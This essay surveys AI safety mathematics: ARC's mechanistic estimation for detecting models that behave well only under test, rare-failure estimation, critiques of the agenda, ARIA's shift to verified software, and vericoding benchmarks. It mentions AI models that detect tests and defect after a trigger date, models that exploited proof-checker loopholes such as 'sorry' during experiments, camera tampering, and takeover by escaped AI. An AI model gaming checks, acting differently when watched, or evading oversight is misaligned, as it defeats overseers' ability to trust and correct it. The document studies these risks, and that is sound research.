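One of ARC's ideas was to explain why a model's results normally look good, and to raise an alarm whenever a result looks good for some other reason. This requires a precise definition of an explanation. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic arguments as a starting point in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. These arguments estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

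Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, are an example. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the chance that n + 2 is prime did not depend on whether n is, both would be prime about once in 190 numbers. Adding up these chances for every number below a million gives about 6,200 pairs, but the true count is 8,169. The estimate is too low because the two numbers' chances of being prime are related. For instance, if n is odd, so is n + 2. Correcting for this and for similar relationships involving division by 3, 5 and larger primes raises the estimate to about 8,250.

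An argument like this is weaker than a proof, since an unnoticed connection could still make it wrong. But it explains more than sampling does. Someone could also estimate the number of twin primes by checking a few thousand random numbers, but they would learn nothing about why there are that many.

Heuristic arguments have a large advantage over proofs because they can presume that unrelated errors partly cancel. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues could not presume this, so some of their bounds were worthless. A heuristic argument can give a useful number in such cases, but without a guarantee.

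ARC now calls the results of such arguments mechanistic estimates. They are computed from a network's weights, without assuming that unseen outputs resemble sampled ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and a crude analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0, but running it on 100 inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0001, because it would count only the 100 observed outputs among the 1,048,576 possible ones. It could reach 1 only if someone supplied a reason, based on the weights, to expect the other outputs to be 1 too.

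This seems unreasonable for an ordinary network. It makes more sense for a system that may behave well only when it detects a test, because good behaviour on 100 tests is then weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted the target of estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computation.

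A single ReLU unit shows how this is possible. If its input Z is a standard normal variable, its average output is

E[max(0, Z)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The output's variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, so an average over 100 random samples has a standard error of about 0.058. Making that error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples.

Sampling does much worse on rare events. If a model fails on one input in a million, a test of 100,000 random inputs will miss the failure about 90% of the time, and a test of a million will miss it 37% of the time. Measuring the failure rate to within about 10% would take around 100 million inputs.

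Understanding the model's structure could greatly reduce the computation this takes. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe's probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and seeing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total.

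Such tiny probabilities matter because they can grow when circumstances change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well unless it believes the year is 2032. Testers could put false dates on newspaper articles, but a clever model might detect inconsistencies, such as the wrong president. If they chose the details at random, a few articles might be convincing. A good estimator could detect the small chance of failure from such articles, even if the testers never produced a convincing one. Developers could then train the model to reduce that estimate.

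ARC's underlying conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network with weights θ. Averaging its output over 1/ε² random inputs x gives an expected squared error of ε² · Var[M(x)]. In its simplest form, the principle says that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, such that

(estimate from θ and π − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)],

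in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The explanation may be at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. People need not be able to understand it, because its only purpose is to help an algorithm produce estimates.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation π could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over random contexts. Because π has limited length, it cannot list an answer for each context. Another version also requires that developers can find π during training, using an amount of computation comparable to the training itself. ARC regards doubling the computation as a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

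The intuition behind the conjecture is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, and a crude estimate is that it outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, when the true figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 inputs to detect the difference. Given an explanation of why only the first 10 bits matter, an estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 checks, it would do only slightly better than sampling, so ARC claims only that estimators can match sampling in the general case.

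ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical conjecture. Its researchers rely on their own judgement to decide whether a given method qualifies, and say they can usually agree. The comparison of errors can show that a method is bad regardless of what its inventors think of it.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC had already tried to estimate the probability of rare events in small transformers with one to four layers. Hilton's team chose output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the network. The most accurate methods were refined forms of sampling, which favor inputs likely to produce the chosen token and then correct the estimate for that bias. The best method that used the network's internal activations was more accurate than ordinary sampling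 but less accurate than the refined forms. ARC still had theoretical reasons to expect that methods based on a network's internals would eventually outperform sampling, so it turned to simpler networks where it could look for the best possible algorithm.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result. It studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks with only basic layers and no attention. The MLPs have random weights, as networks do before training, and inputs drawn at random from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate a network's average output over these inputs for one particular set of weights.

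Their method, cumulant propagation, summarises the values in each layer with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. The method starts with the known cumulants of the input and computes those of each layer in turn, using an exact rule for multiplication by a weight matrix and an approximate formula for each ReLU layer. The result is an estimate of the network's average output.

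Two units are enough to show the approximation. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let y = ReLU(Z₁) − ReLU(Z₂). Each ReLU output has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so y has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. Treating y as normal gives an estimate of 0.399 × √0.682, or about 0.329, for the average of ReLU(y) in the next layer. The true value is 1/(2√π), or about 0.282. The estimate is 17% too high because y is far from normal, with a value of exactly 0 a quarter of the time.

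A sum of many independent numbers is much closer to normal. If y were the sum of 128 such differences, the same shortcut would be wrong by only about 0.04%. Cumulant propagation therefore works best on wide networks, and tracking higher-order cumulants removes more of the remaining error. Wu and colleagues find that tracking cumulants up to order K in a network of width n gives a mean squared error that shrinks like 1/n^K.

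They prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm can match the accuracy of sampling in about 1/n of the time if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of the experiments use ReLU. In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

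The method also did well on rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a value in the network's last layer exceeds 3, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the typical error was under 30% of the true value. That many samples would almost always include no such events.

Theory contributed directly to these results. An analysis of the errors had shown that the obvious version of the algorithm would fail, because cumulants that involve the same unit more than once are unusually large. Wu and colleagues made two adjustments to deal with this. When they removed both, the error stopped shrinking with width, as the analysis had predicted.

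So far, the advantage over sampling is in the number of arithmetic operations, not in running time, because the current program spends most of its time on steps that involve little arithmetic. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The small network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent. The researchers suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

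In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest first used networks with eight hidden layers, a depth at which the published method struggles, and later moved to networks with 32. The best early entries seem to have combined cumulant propagation with trained networks that take the cumulant estimates as input. Because these trained networks learn from examples, scores can improve without better mechanistic analysis.

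One contestant asked for a version with trained networks, since those are what matter for safety. An ARC researcher agreed that trained networks are the real goal, but replied that they still contain most of the messiness of random ones, with learned structure added, so researchers who can't analyse a random network will not know whether they have understood a trained one. Starting with random networks is reasonable, but success so far tests only the easier step, which is analysing random networks. A score on those networks could mislead ARC, just as the sparse autoencoder score misled DeepMind's interpretability team.

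### Small trained networks

ARC has also tested its methods on trained networks, but these are tiny. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The ones ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has 10 weights, takes two numbers as inputs and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. ARC's researchers showed that its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six sectors of the plane. In four sectors, the network is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the inputs are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000. The calculation takes only a few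 operations, while estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

A network with 32 weights takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries in the network's weights to avoid checking every case.

ARC has not matched sampling on a network with 432 weights, and would consider doing so a major breakthrough. The network reads ten numbers and finds the second-largest correctly 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units approximately compute. Several of these units track the largest number so far with one position left out, which is useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum once the largest is left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the other 11 units are more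 densely connected, and the approximation errors grow as the units become more complex. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described the target as surprisingly difficult for networks of this size.

| Network | Weights | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 2 hidden layers | about 200,000 | about 1,000 times better |
| Random, 4 hidden layers | about 330,000 | 10 to 100 times better |
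| Random, 8 hidden layers | about 590,000 | worse when tracking fourth-order cumulants |
| Trained, reads 2 numbers | 10 | much better |
| Trained, reads 3 numbers | 32 | about equal |
| Trained, reads 10 numbers | 432 | no competitive estimate yet |

ARC can therefore analyse hundreds of thousands of random weights better than 432 trained ones. The obstacle is learned structure more than size.

These networks also show why ARC changed its standard. Under the older standard, surprise accounting, researchers add up the bits of coincidence that an explanation leaves or relies on. They count a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied. The explanation of the 10-weight network comes to about 40 bits, which plausibly meets this standard. But Hilton says it was never clear why an explanation had to meet such formal requirements. An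 estimate that beats sampling has an obvious use, and ARC generally considers that target easier to reach than full understanding.

### Neyman's account of the change

In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman wrote that ARC's progress in 2025 had come "at the fastest pace that I've seen since I first interned in 2022". Neyman attributes most of that progress to adopting a goal that was more concrete and more closely tied to applications. Before that, ARC wanted mechanistic estimates of mathematical quantities but had no benchmark to judge whether its methods were good enough.

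This assessment comes from someone who co-wrote the 2022 paper and was judging their own group, in a post that also advertised jobs there. They compared ARC only with its own past, and the results they described were not yet ready for publication.

The post announced an algorithm for random MLPs and sketched a proof, and in May 2026 Wu and colleagues published the algorithm with full proofs and code. The post also reported substantial progress on networks with a single hidden layer and a trained output layer, but Wu and colleagues still list trained MLPs as a key challenge. The claim of faster progress therefore holds up well for random networks but has much less support for trained ones.

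It is harder to confirm that the new target caused the progress, since we can't compare ARC with a version of itself that kept the old goals. AI assistance was also improving at the time and may also have contributed. Still, Neyman's explanation fits the details, because finding that the method wins with four layers and struggles with eight required something to compare it with.

The abstract phase was also useful. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits in an appendix to their 2022 paper. This gives some support to the view that mathematicians should develop tools before they know where they will apply. But researchers learned how accurate the method had to be, and where it failed, only when they compared it with sampling three years later.

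### What is still missing

In June 2026 Michael Winer, who worked on the random-network results, gave a personal account of the agenda in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC hopes to record the structure that forms in a model during training and use that record to improve a mechanistic estimator. ARC would then combine the estimator with a description of the model's likely inputs to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and train the model to make that chance acceptably small.

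Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The 10-weight network presumably counts as trivial. ARC's best guess is that explanations of structure should resemble compressed descriptions. For example, a short program containing the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. But running it repeats the whole training process, so a useful explanation might also include longer programs that run faster.

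Obfuscation is another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes watching the structure form during training, before it can be hidden. This would require access to the whole training process, and it might not help with a new model built on an old one whose training nobody had watched.

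ARC also has not worked out a method for real data. Its published results assume inputs from a distribution with a known formula, but no formula exists for the messages people send to a chatbot. Winer accepts that researchers have to learn about those messages from samples, because no analysis of the weights will show how often people ask for help with homework. The argument for allowing this is that training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, but nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. Winer describes the remaining problems as well-defined technical questions that ARC has barely started on.

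ARC has no agreed target for alignment. Its method needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or outcomes as good or bad. One option is to score them by the user's later judgement, but the system must then make things better without manipulating that judgement. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

ARC has mostly paused work on raising an alarm when a result looks good for the wrong reason. Winer cannot say how such an alarm would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. ARC's faster progress has therefore come on a narrower problem than the one it started with. Even with a perfect estimator, developers would learn only how often some detector reports a catastrophe, and the detector might miss a robbery that the camera did not show.

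### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he became very sceptical of its plans. He later published a detailed critique with ARC's support. He put the chance that the full agenda would succeed at about 0%, while ARC's researchers usually said 10–20%. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York.

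Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model learns from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of the weights can explain those events. Any explanation of the model must therefore include some unexplained facts. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" can be one of them, the explanation offers no protection against a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts could be left unexplained.

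He also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on what matters. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model never learned, before finding anything related to deception. A model's success can also depend on things outside it. If it uses a calculator or hires people, an explanation has to include facts about calculators or about people's goals. But if explanations can appeal to goals, one might be that a system guards a vault well because guarding the vault is its goal. That explanation would be equally consistent with a system that tampers with the cameras.

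An ARC researcher replied in 2025 that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful even if the full plan changed. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that any realistic application to alignment would face the problem of learned facts, but still thought the problem would be easier to solve once ARC had a working theory of explanations for simpler cases.

By 2026 ARC had adopted a more ambitious goal. It aims to explain everything in a purely computational setting, such as a game of chess, and to accept unexplained facts only about outside data. A chess program's low chance of winning after it loses its queen would no longer count as a brute fact. The estimator should be able to derive that chance from the weights and the rules, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC also no longer expects to need a rule for deciding which details to explain. The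 explanation would describe all the learned structure and be roughly as long as the network itself, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by calculating for longer. For outside data, ARC would prefer the simplest sufficient facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", to facts like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

The measurable target handles the problem of where to draw a line better than before, and it makes ARC's claims easier to refute. But it makes the plan more ambitious, because ARC must now explain all the learned structure in a network. The 432-weight network is purely computational and uses no outside data, and ARC cannot yet explain enough of it to match sampling. Matolcsi thanked ARC for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

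### Christiano's return

Christiano, who had led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and planned to spend most of the next six months on its research agenda. His main reason was that ordinary alignment methods might stop working, and he put the chance of this happening before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. AI systems might learn to seek reward or pursue their own goals while avoiding penalties, and people might no longer recognise harmful behaviour even when someone pointed it out. A delay at that point would give people months or years, but they would be busy with emergencies, so he wanted work on a fallback plan to be under way already.

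He thinks the plan depends on two claims. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one when a calculation surprised them. The second, which he puts at under 50%, is that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are guesses by the person who designed the agenda, so they deserve the same caution as Neyman's testimony, though they are modest. Christiano also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will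 find out within 6 to 12 months.

ARC may not have much longer than that. Christiano (2026) wrote in September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, that fully automating AI research could take from several months to several years. Two months later, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down.

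## The shift from proving AI systems safe to proving their output correct

If Christiano's timetable is right, ARC may not have time to learn how to explain a large network's weights. Another approach is to leave the network unexplained and require a proof that each output is correct. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has moved in this direction since 2024, largely because AI improved faster than its leaders expected.

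### The 2024 plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, is backing the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of what another AI system might do and lets it act only within agreed limits.

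Existing AI models would help experts write the world model and the safety specification, and would search for proofs. A training process would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. People would deploy this network only after a small, trusted program had checked a proof that the network met the specification.

One of Dalrymple's sample specifications compares two futures:

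P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, but would not be if it did nothing) < 0.0001.

This avoids blaming a power grid's controller for accidents that would have happened anyway. But the world model must then describe both futures, and the controller may do nothing about a blackout it could have prevented.

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to refute a common objection:

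- **Scaffolding** would provide languages and tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Its target was the claim that nobody can specify safety in the real world.
- **Machine learning** would train a controller that came with a proof and still outperformed uncertified ones, in order to refute the claim that provable safety costs too much performance.
- **Applications** would get an organisation to use such a system in practice, since sceptics said that nobody would.

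The demonstrations also had a political purpose. Dalrymple modelled AI development as a game in which each player can race ahead or agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. If the safe route took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way, the agreement could be stable, meaning that no player would gain by being the only one to leave. The mathematics was supposed to encourage such an agreement by showing that a safe route existed.

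### Why the plan changed

ARIA abandoned the machine-learning area first. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA originally planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation after up to five teams had spent three and a half months writing full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he had expected. He would probably have chosen none of the teams, because he now expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the capabilities that ARIA wanted them to build.

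The £18 million went to the first technical area, which is now called tooling. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's second thesis, gives two reasons for the new direction: AI has progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann therefore wants the programme to make society more resilient to dangerous AI, instead of trying to persuade everyone to use powerful AI only through a gatekeeper.

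Dalrymple had already given another reason for turning to software. If AI is going to transform society sooner, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and feedback is much faster in information technology. A team can attack a verified firewall as soon as it is finished, but a power company would take far longer to let an experimental controller run part of the grid.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page adds another reason. ARIA originally wanted the applications to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer AI to users than a general-purpose chatbot. This made sense as long as developers might keep models with dangerous uses away from the public. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false, and a safer product reduces overall risk less if the dangerous one is also available.

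ARIA therefore dropped its second round of grants for physical systems, although first-round projects will run to completion. The programme's first focus is now cybersecurity. Ammann (2026) argues for this choice in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI models have reportedly found thousands of security flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in some of the world's most carefully audited code. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but attackers can exploit a flaw until the fix reaches every affected machine. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone installs the software.

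One precedent is HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. It built formally verified flight software, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. The difficulty was the labour required. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one and a half lines per person per working day. ARIA hopes that AI can greatly reduce this labour. It has committed £22 million to eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones and other devices. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and in each cycle a separate team attacks what they have built.

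ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann after almost three years and remains a technical adviser. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said that he no longer thought an international slowdown was feasible but expected many AI systems to be aligned. He put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022.

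### What the case shows about early mathematics

ARIA cancelled the part of the programme most closely tied to current neural networks and spent the money on mathematics and tools. The machine-learning work lost its value because networks improved. A specification language is useful whichever network writes in it. Close ties to current systems can therefore be a weakness in early research.

But the case does not show that the mathematics works. So far the programme has mostly paid for theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists category theorists, specialists in probability, and Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism. The work is meant to produce a document defining the languages that people and AI systems will use to write world models, specifications and proofs. In the interview, Dalrymple said that this document would run to hundreds of pages and was due in September 2026. He said that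 there was no world-modelling tool for people to try yet, and that he expected useful ones at the end of 2027. Until engineers use these tools, nobody will know whether the definitions suit the power grids and supply chains they are meant to describe.

In 2022 Dalrymple predicted that an early version of the plan would take five to ten years, which one critic thought absurdly optimistic. The work is still roughly on schedule, but Dalrymple now thinks it would already have to be finished to serve its original purpose. MIRI also started early and still ran out of time. But anyone who had waited for a better understanding of neural networks would be even further behind.

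The move to cybersecurity supports the critics of untested theory. When the programme's leaders had to choose where mathematics could help soonest, they chose a field with fast feedback, and they paid people to attack the results. Cybersecurity also has many components whose correct behaviour people can already describe.

The case provides almost no evidence on whether a theory of ideal agents will ever fit a trained network, because the programme never needed such a theory. The 2024 plan included proofs about neural networks, but only about controllers trained to be easy to verify. Its largest failed assumption was that governments would agree to use a gatekeeper, which no theorem could have established.

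### How a model writes code with a proof

Much of the new plan depends on AI models that can take a formal specification and write both a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from an informal description.

One task is to add two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the units first, so 1, 1, 0 stands for 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The specification requires the output to be a list of 0s and 1s whose value is the sum of the two inputs' values, but it doesn't prescribe a method. A model could use the one children learn, adding column by column and carrying a 1 when necessary, while treating missing digits as 0.

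To prove that this always works, the model can supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however many columns the program has processed. Let Aₖ and Bₖ be the values of the first k digits of the two inputs, Sₖ the value of the k digits written so far, and c the current carry. The invariant is

Sₖ + 2ᵏ · c = Aₖ + Bₖ.

It holds at the start, when every term is 0. In the next column, the program adds digits a and b to the carry, writes a digit d and carries c′, where a + b + c = d + 2c′. The left side becomes

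Sₖ + 2ᵏ · d + 2ᵏ⁺¹ · c′ = Sₖ + 2ᵏ · (a + b + c).

By the invariant, this equals Aₖ + Bₖ + 2ᵏ · (a + b), which is the new right side. After the last column, the program writes the remaining carry as an extra digit, so the output is correct for numbers of every length.

A proof checker verifies each step. If a step fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, and it may change the program to make the proof easier. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts on most tasks.

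Bursuc and colleagues also had to check for cheating, because proof languages let people leave gaps while they work. In Lean, the word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof. In Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the language Rust, a programmer can tell the checker to assume a false statement, from which anything follows. The researchers rejected answers that used such tricks, including some they discovered only when models used them during the experiments. Once these loopholes are closed, it is much harder to get a faulty program past a proof checker than past a set of tests, since a program can pass tests by handling only the tested cases. Dalrymple therefore hopes that AI companies will use such checkers to train their models.

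### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, about half of them new. Bursuc and colleagues used the 10,868 that passed their quality checks. In September 2025 they reported that general-purpose models, with no special training, succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a programming language designed for verification. Both Dafny and Verus leave most logical steps to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean proof has to spell out more of the argument.

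These figures do not compare the three languages on equal terms, because about 63% of the Lean tasks came from a collection with no counterpart in Dafny or Verus. Some tasks in that collection require writing several functions and proving that they work together. One requires two operations on a data structure called a heap and a proof that removing the heap's elements one by one produces a sorted list.

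Success rates rose quickly in 2026. *WybeCoder* (March 2026) introduced a system for verifying programs with loops and changing variables in Lean. With a small computing budget, its method raised the success rate on the Verina benchmark from 15% to 55%, and performance kept improving as the budget grew by several orders of magnitude.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, May 2026) reported much higher success rates on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks that is also part of the vericoding benchmark. In CLEVER, a model must write the specification as well as the program and proofs. On tasks whose premises were sound, the best of three AI systems succeeded 96.2% of the time. The paper concludes that CLEVER is now easier for such systems than its designers intended.

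In June 2026, Breen, Letson and colleagues reported in *AxDafny* that their system had verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, or 92.7%. These tasks supply the program and ask only for the missing parts of the proof. Breen and colleagues put their result 6.5 percentage points above the best comparable earlier one. Tegmark reported a higher figure for Dafny, 96%, in 2025, so the two figures are probably not directly comparable.

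Most of these tasks involve no more than a few functions, but real software has many parts that depend on one another. *Vero* (2026) tests AI agents on whole collections of code in Lean and gives credit only if an agent proves every specification. Partial credit would be misleading, because an agent could prove all the easy specifications and skip the one its program violates.

In an example closer to practical use, according to Ammann, the team that develops Lean used general-purpose AI in 2026 to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in Lean. The team then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. A few years earlier, this would have needed specialists in formal proof. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this specification, so someone still has to require that the compressed files be smaller and that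 other programs can read them.

### The shortage of specifications

Incorrect specifications are a more serious problem than the difficulty of the proofs. Sosso and colleagues found that the official specification was arguably wrong in 80 of CLEVER's 161 tasks, even though the benchmark's creators had accepted every specification. The tasks are short programming exercises described in plain English, and formal-verification specialists had written or reviewed the specifications. Errors are likely to be at least as common in specifications for an operating system.

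Some errors make a specification too weak. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications with similarly trivial solutions in a random sample from their own benchmark. Some were the result of faulty AI translation, but others were incomplete specifications written by people.

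Other cases have no single right answer. An instruction to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 2, 3 could call for either 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3. CLEVER accepts a model's specification only if the model can prove that it is equivalent to the official one. If the official specification uses one reading, a specification based on the other will fail, even though it may be just as reasonable. The proof shows only whether the two specifications are equivalent, so it can't determine which reading the user wanted.

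Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, objects more broadly that usable specifications seldom exist. Programmers usually start from informal requests and change the program as users complain. After ten years, the only complete description of what a program does may be its code. An AI system could turn that code into a specification and prove that the code meets it, but the specification would include all the bugs.

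Quinn Dougherty, a co-author of the vericoding benchmark and an advocate of formal methods for AI security, largely accepts this objection. Dougherty thinks formal methods can still be useful for pure functions such as binary addition or file compression, whose output depends only on their input and which change nothing else. Most software also reads files, sends messages and waits for other programs, and Dougherty thinks specifications for such behaviour are a long way off. That seems too pessimistic for small, important components. The verified parts of seL4 and the HACMS helicopter did far more than compute pure functions, although specifying and verifying them took years.

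AI can also help write specifications. The systems that Sosso and colleagues tested wrote arguably valid ones for up to 98.8% of CLEVER's tasks, a far better record than that of the official specifications. But each task came with a short description of what the user wanted. No such description exists for "does not manipulate its users", and people would disagree about whether a proposed definition was right.

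Dalrymple roughly guesses that 5–12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify so completely that only one answer is correct. A specification can be usable without being that complete, so verified output could cover a larger share. Even so, if his guess is close, most economic activity falls outside the safest version of the plan. This helps explain why the plan needed an international agreement, since a country that gave up that activity would be at a disadvantage.

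As proofs become easier to produce, people will have to trust specifications that they have had less time to consider. Ammann's second thesis includes plans for tools to help with this problem. They would look for unusual cases, hidden assumptions and examples that a specification wrongly allows, so that people can concentrate on the decisions that only they can make. Such tools can be useful without being perfect. If one shows that a sorting specification accepts an empty list as the output for a non-empty input, the user will immediately see that the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

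### Proofs as one layer of protection

Dougherty wants to protect the software that people would rely on if an AI system turned against them. Dougherty does not want to prove that an AI system is aligned, and expects a powerful system to exploit any specification of human values. In this view, formal verification is one of several layers of defence, each with different weaknesses.

This layer of defence can fail through side channels or because its specifications do not match the world. Dougherty thinks earlier proposals caused trouble by presenting proofs as a substitute for other defences.

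An invented example shows why an imperfect layer of defense is worth having. Suppose an attacker must break through a network connection and then take over a power station's controller, with a 20% chance of success at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing both is 4%. If verifying the connection's software lowers the chance of breaking through it only to 5%, because other ways in remain, the combined chance still falls to 1%. But if both systems run on the same faulty chip, one attack may defeat both, and the true figure will be higher.

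Dougherty gives two reasons to do this work for the sake of AI safety in particular. Secure power grids and communications would make it harder for an AI system that had escaped human control to take over, which would give people more time to respond. The threat of such a system could also justify spending more on security than the threat from ordinary criminals does. An AI safety researcher told Dougherty that their plans relied heavily on SSH, a standard program for logging in to remote computers, and asked whether someone could make sure it was not broken.

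The same method could limit what a powerful AI system can do, if people let it affect the outside world only through programs that provably meet a specification. Dougherty expects AI to become very good at finding proofs before it becomes capable of the most extreme harm, so such restrictions might be useful for a time. Dougherty does not expect them to contain a system of unlimited ability.

Work on proving AI output correct meets the demanding standards of productivity better than most mathematics for AI safety. It changes what engineers build, and it plausibly reduces risk without any theory of what networks compute. Verified software can make a dangerous AI system less able to cause harm, but without such a theory it can't be used to tell whether the system is dangerous.

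### What cheap proofs do to the dispute

AI systems now solve major open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that Lean can check. In 2026, for example, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If AI can settle questions that mathematicians could not answer for decades, it will soon prove, on request, many of the lemmas that safety researchers need.

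The case for starting the mathematics early depended partly on proofs being slow. Suppose a theory needs three years of work on definitions and six years of work on proofs, and that people will have four years between understanding neural networks and needing the theory. Anyone who waits for that understanding before starting will finish five years late. If AI reduces the time for proofs to three months, they will finish nine months early. Six years spent proving theorems in advance would then have been wasted, especially as some of the theorems would have turned out to be about the wrong objects.

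But if people will have only two years, waiting makes them 15 months late, and the delay comes from the work on definitions. So now that proofs take little effort, the case for proving theorems in advance is weaker, and definitions have become the main reason to start early. People still disagree about whether researchers can find the right definitions before they understand the networks.

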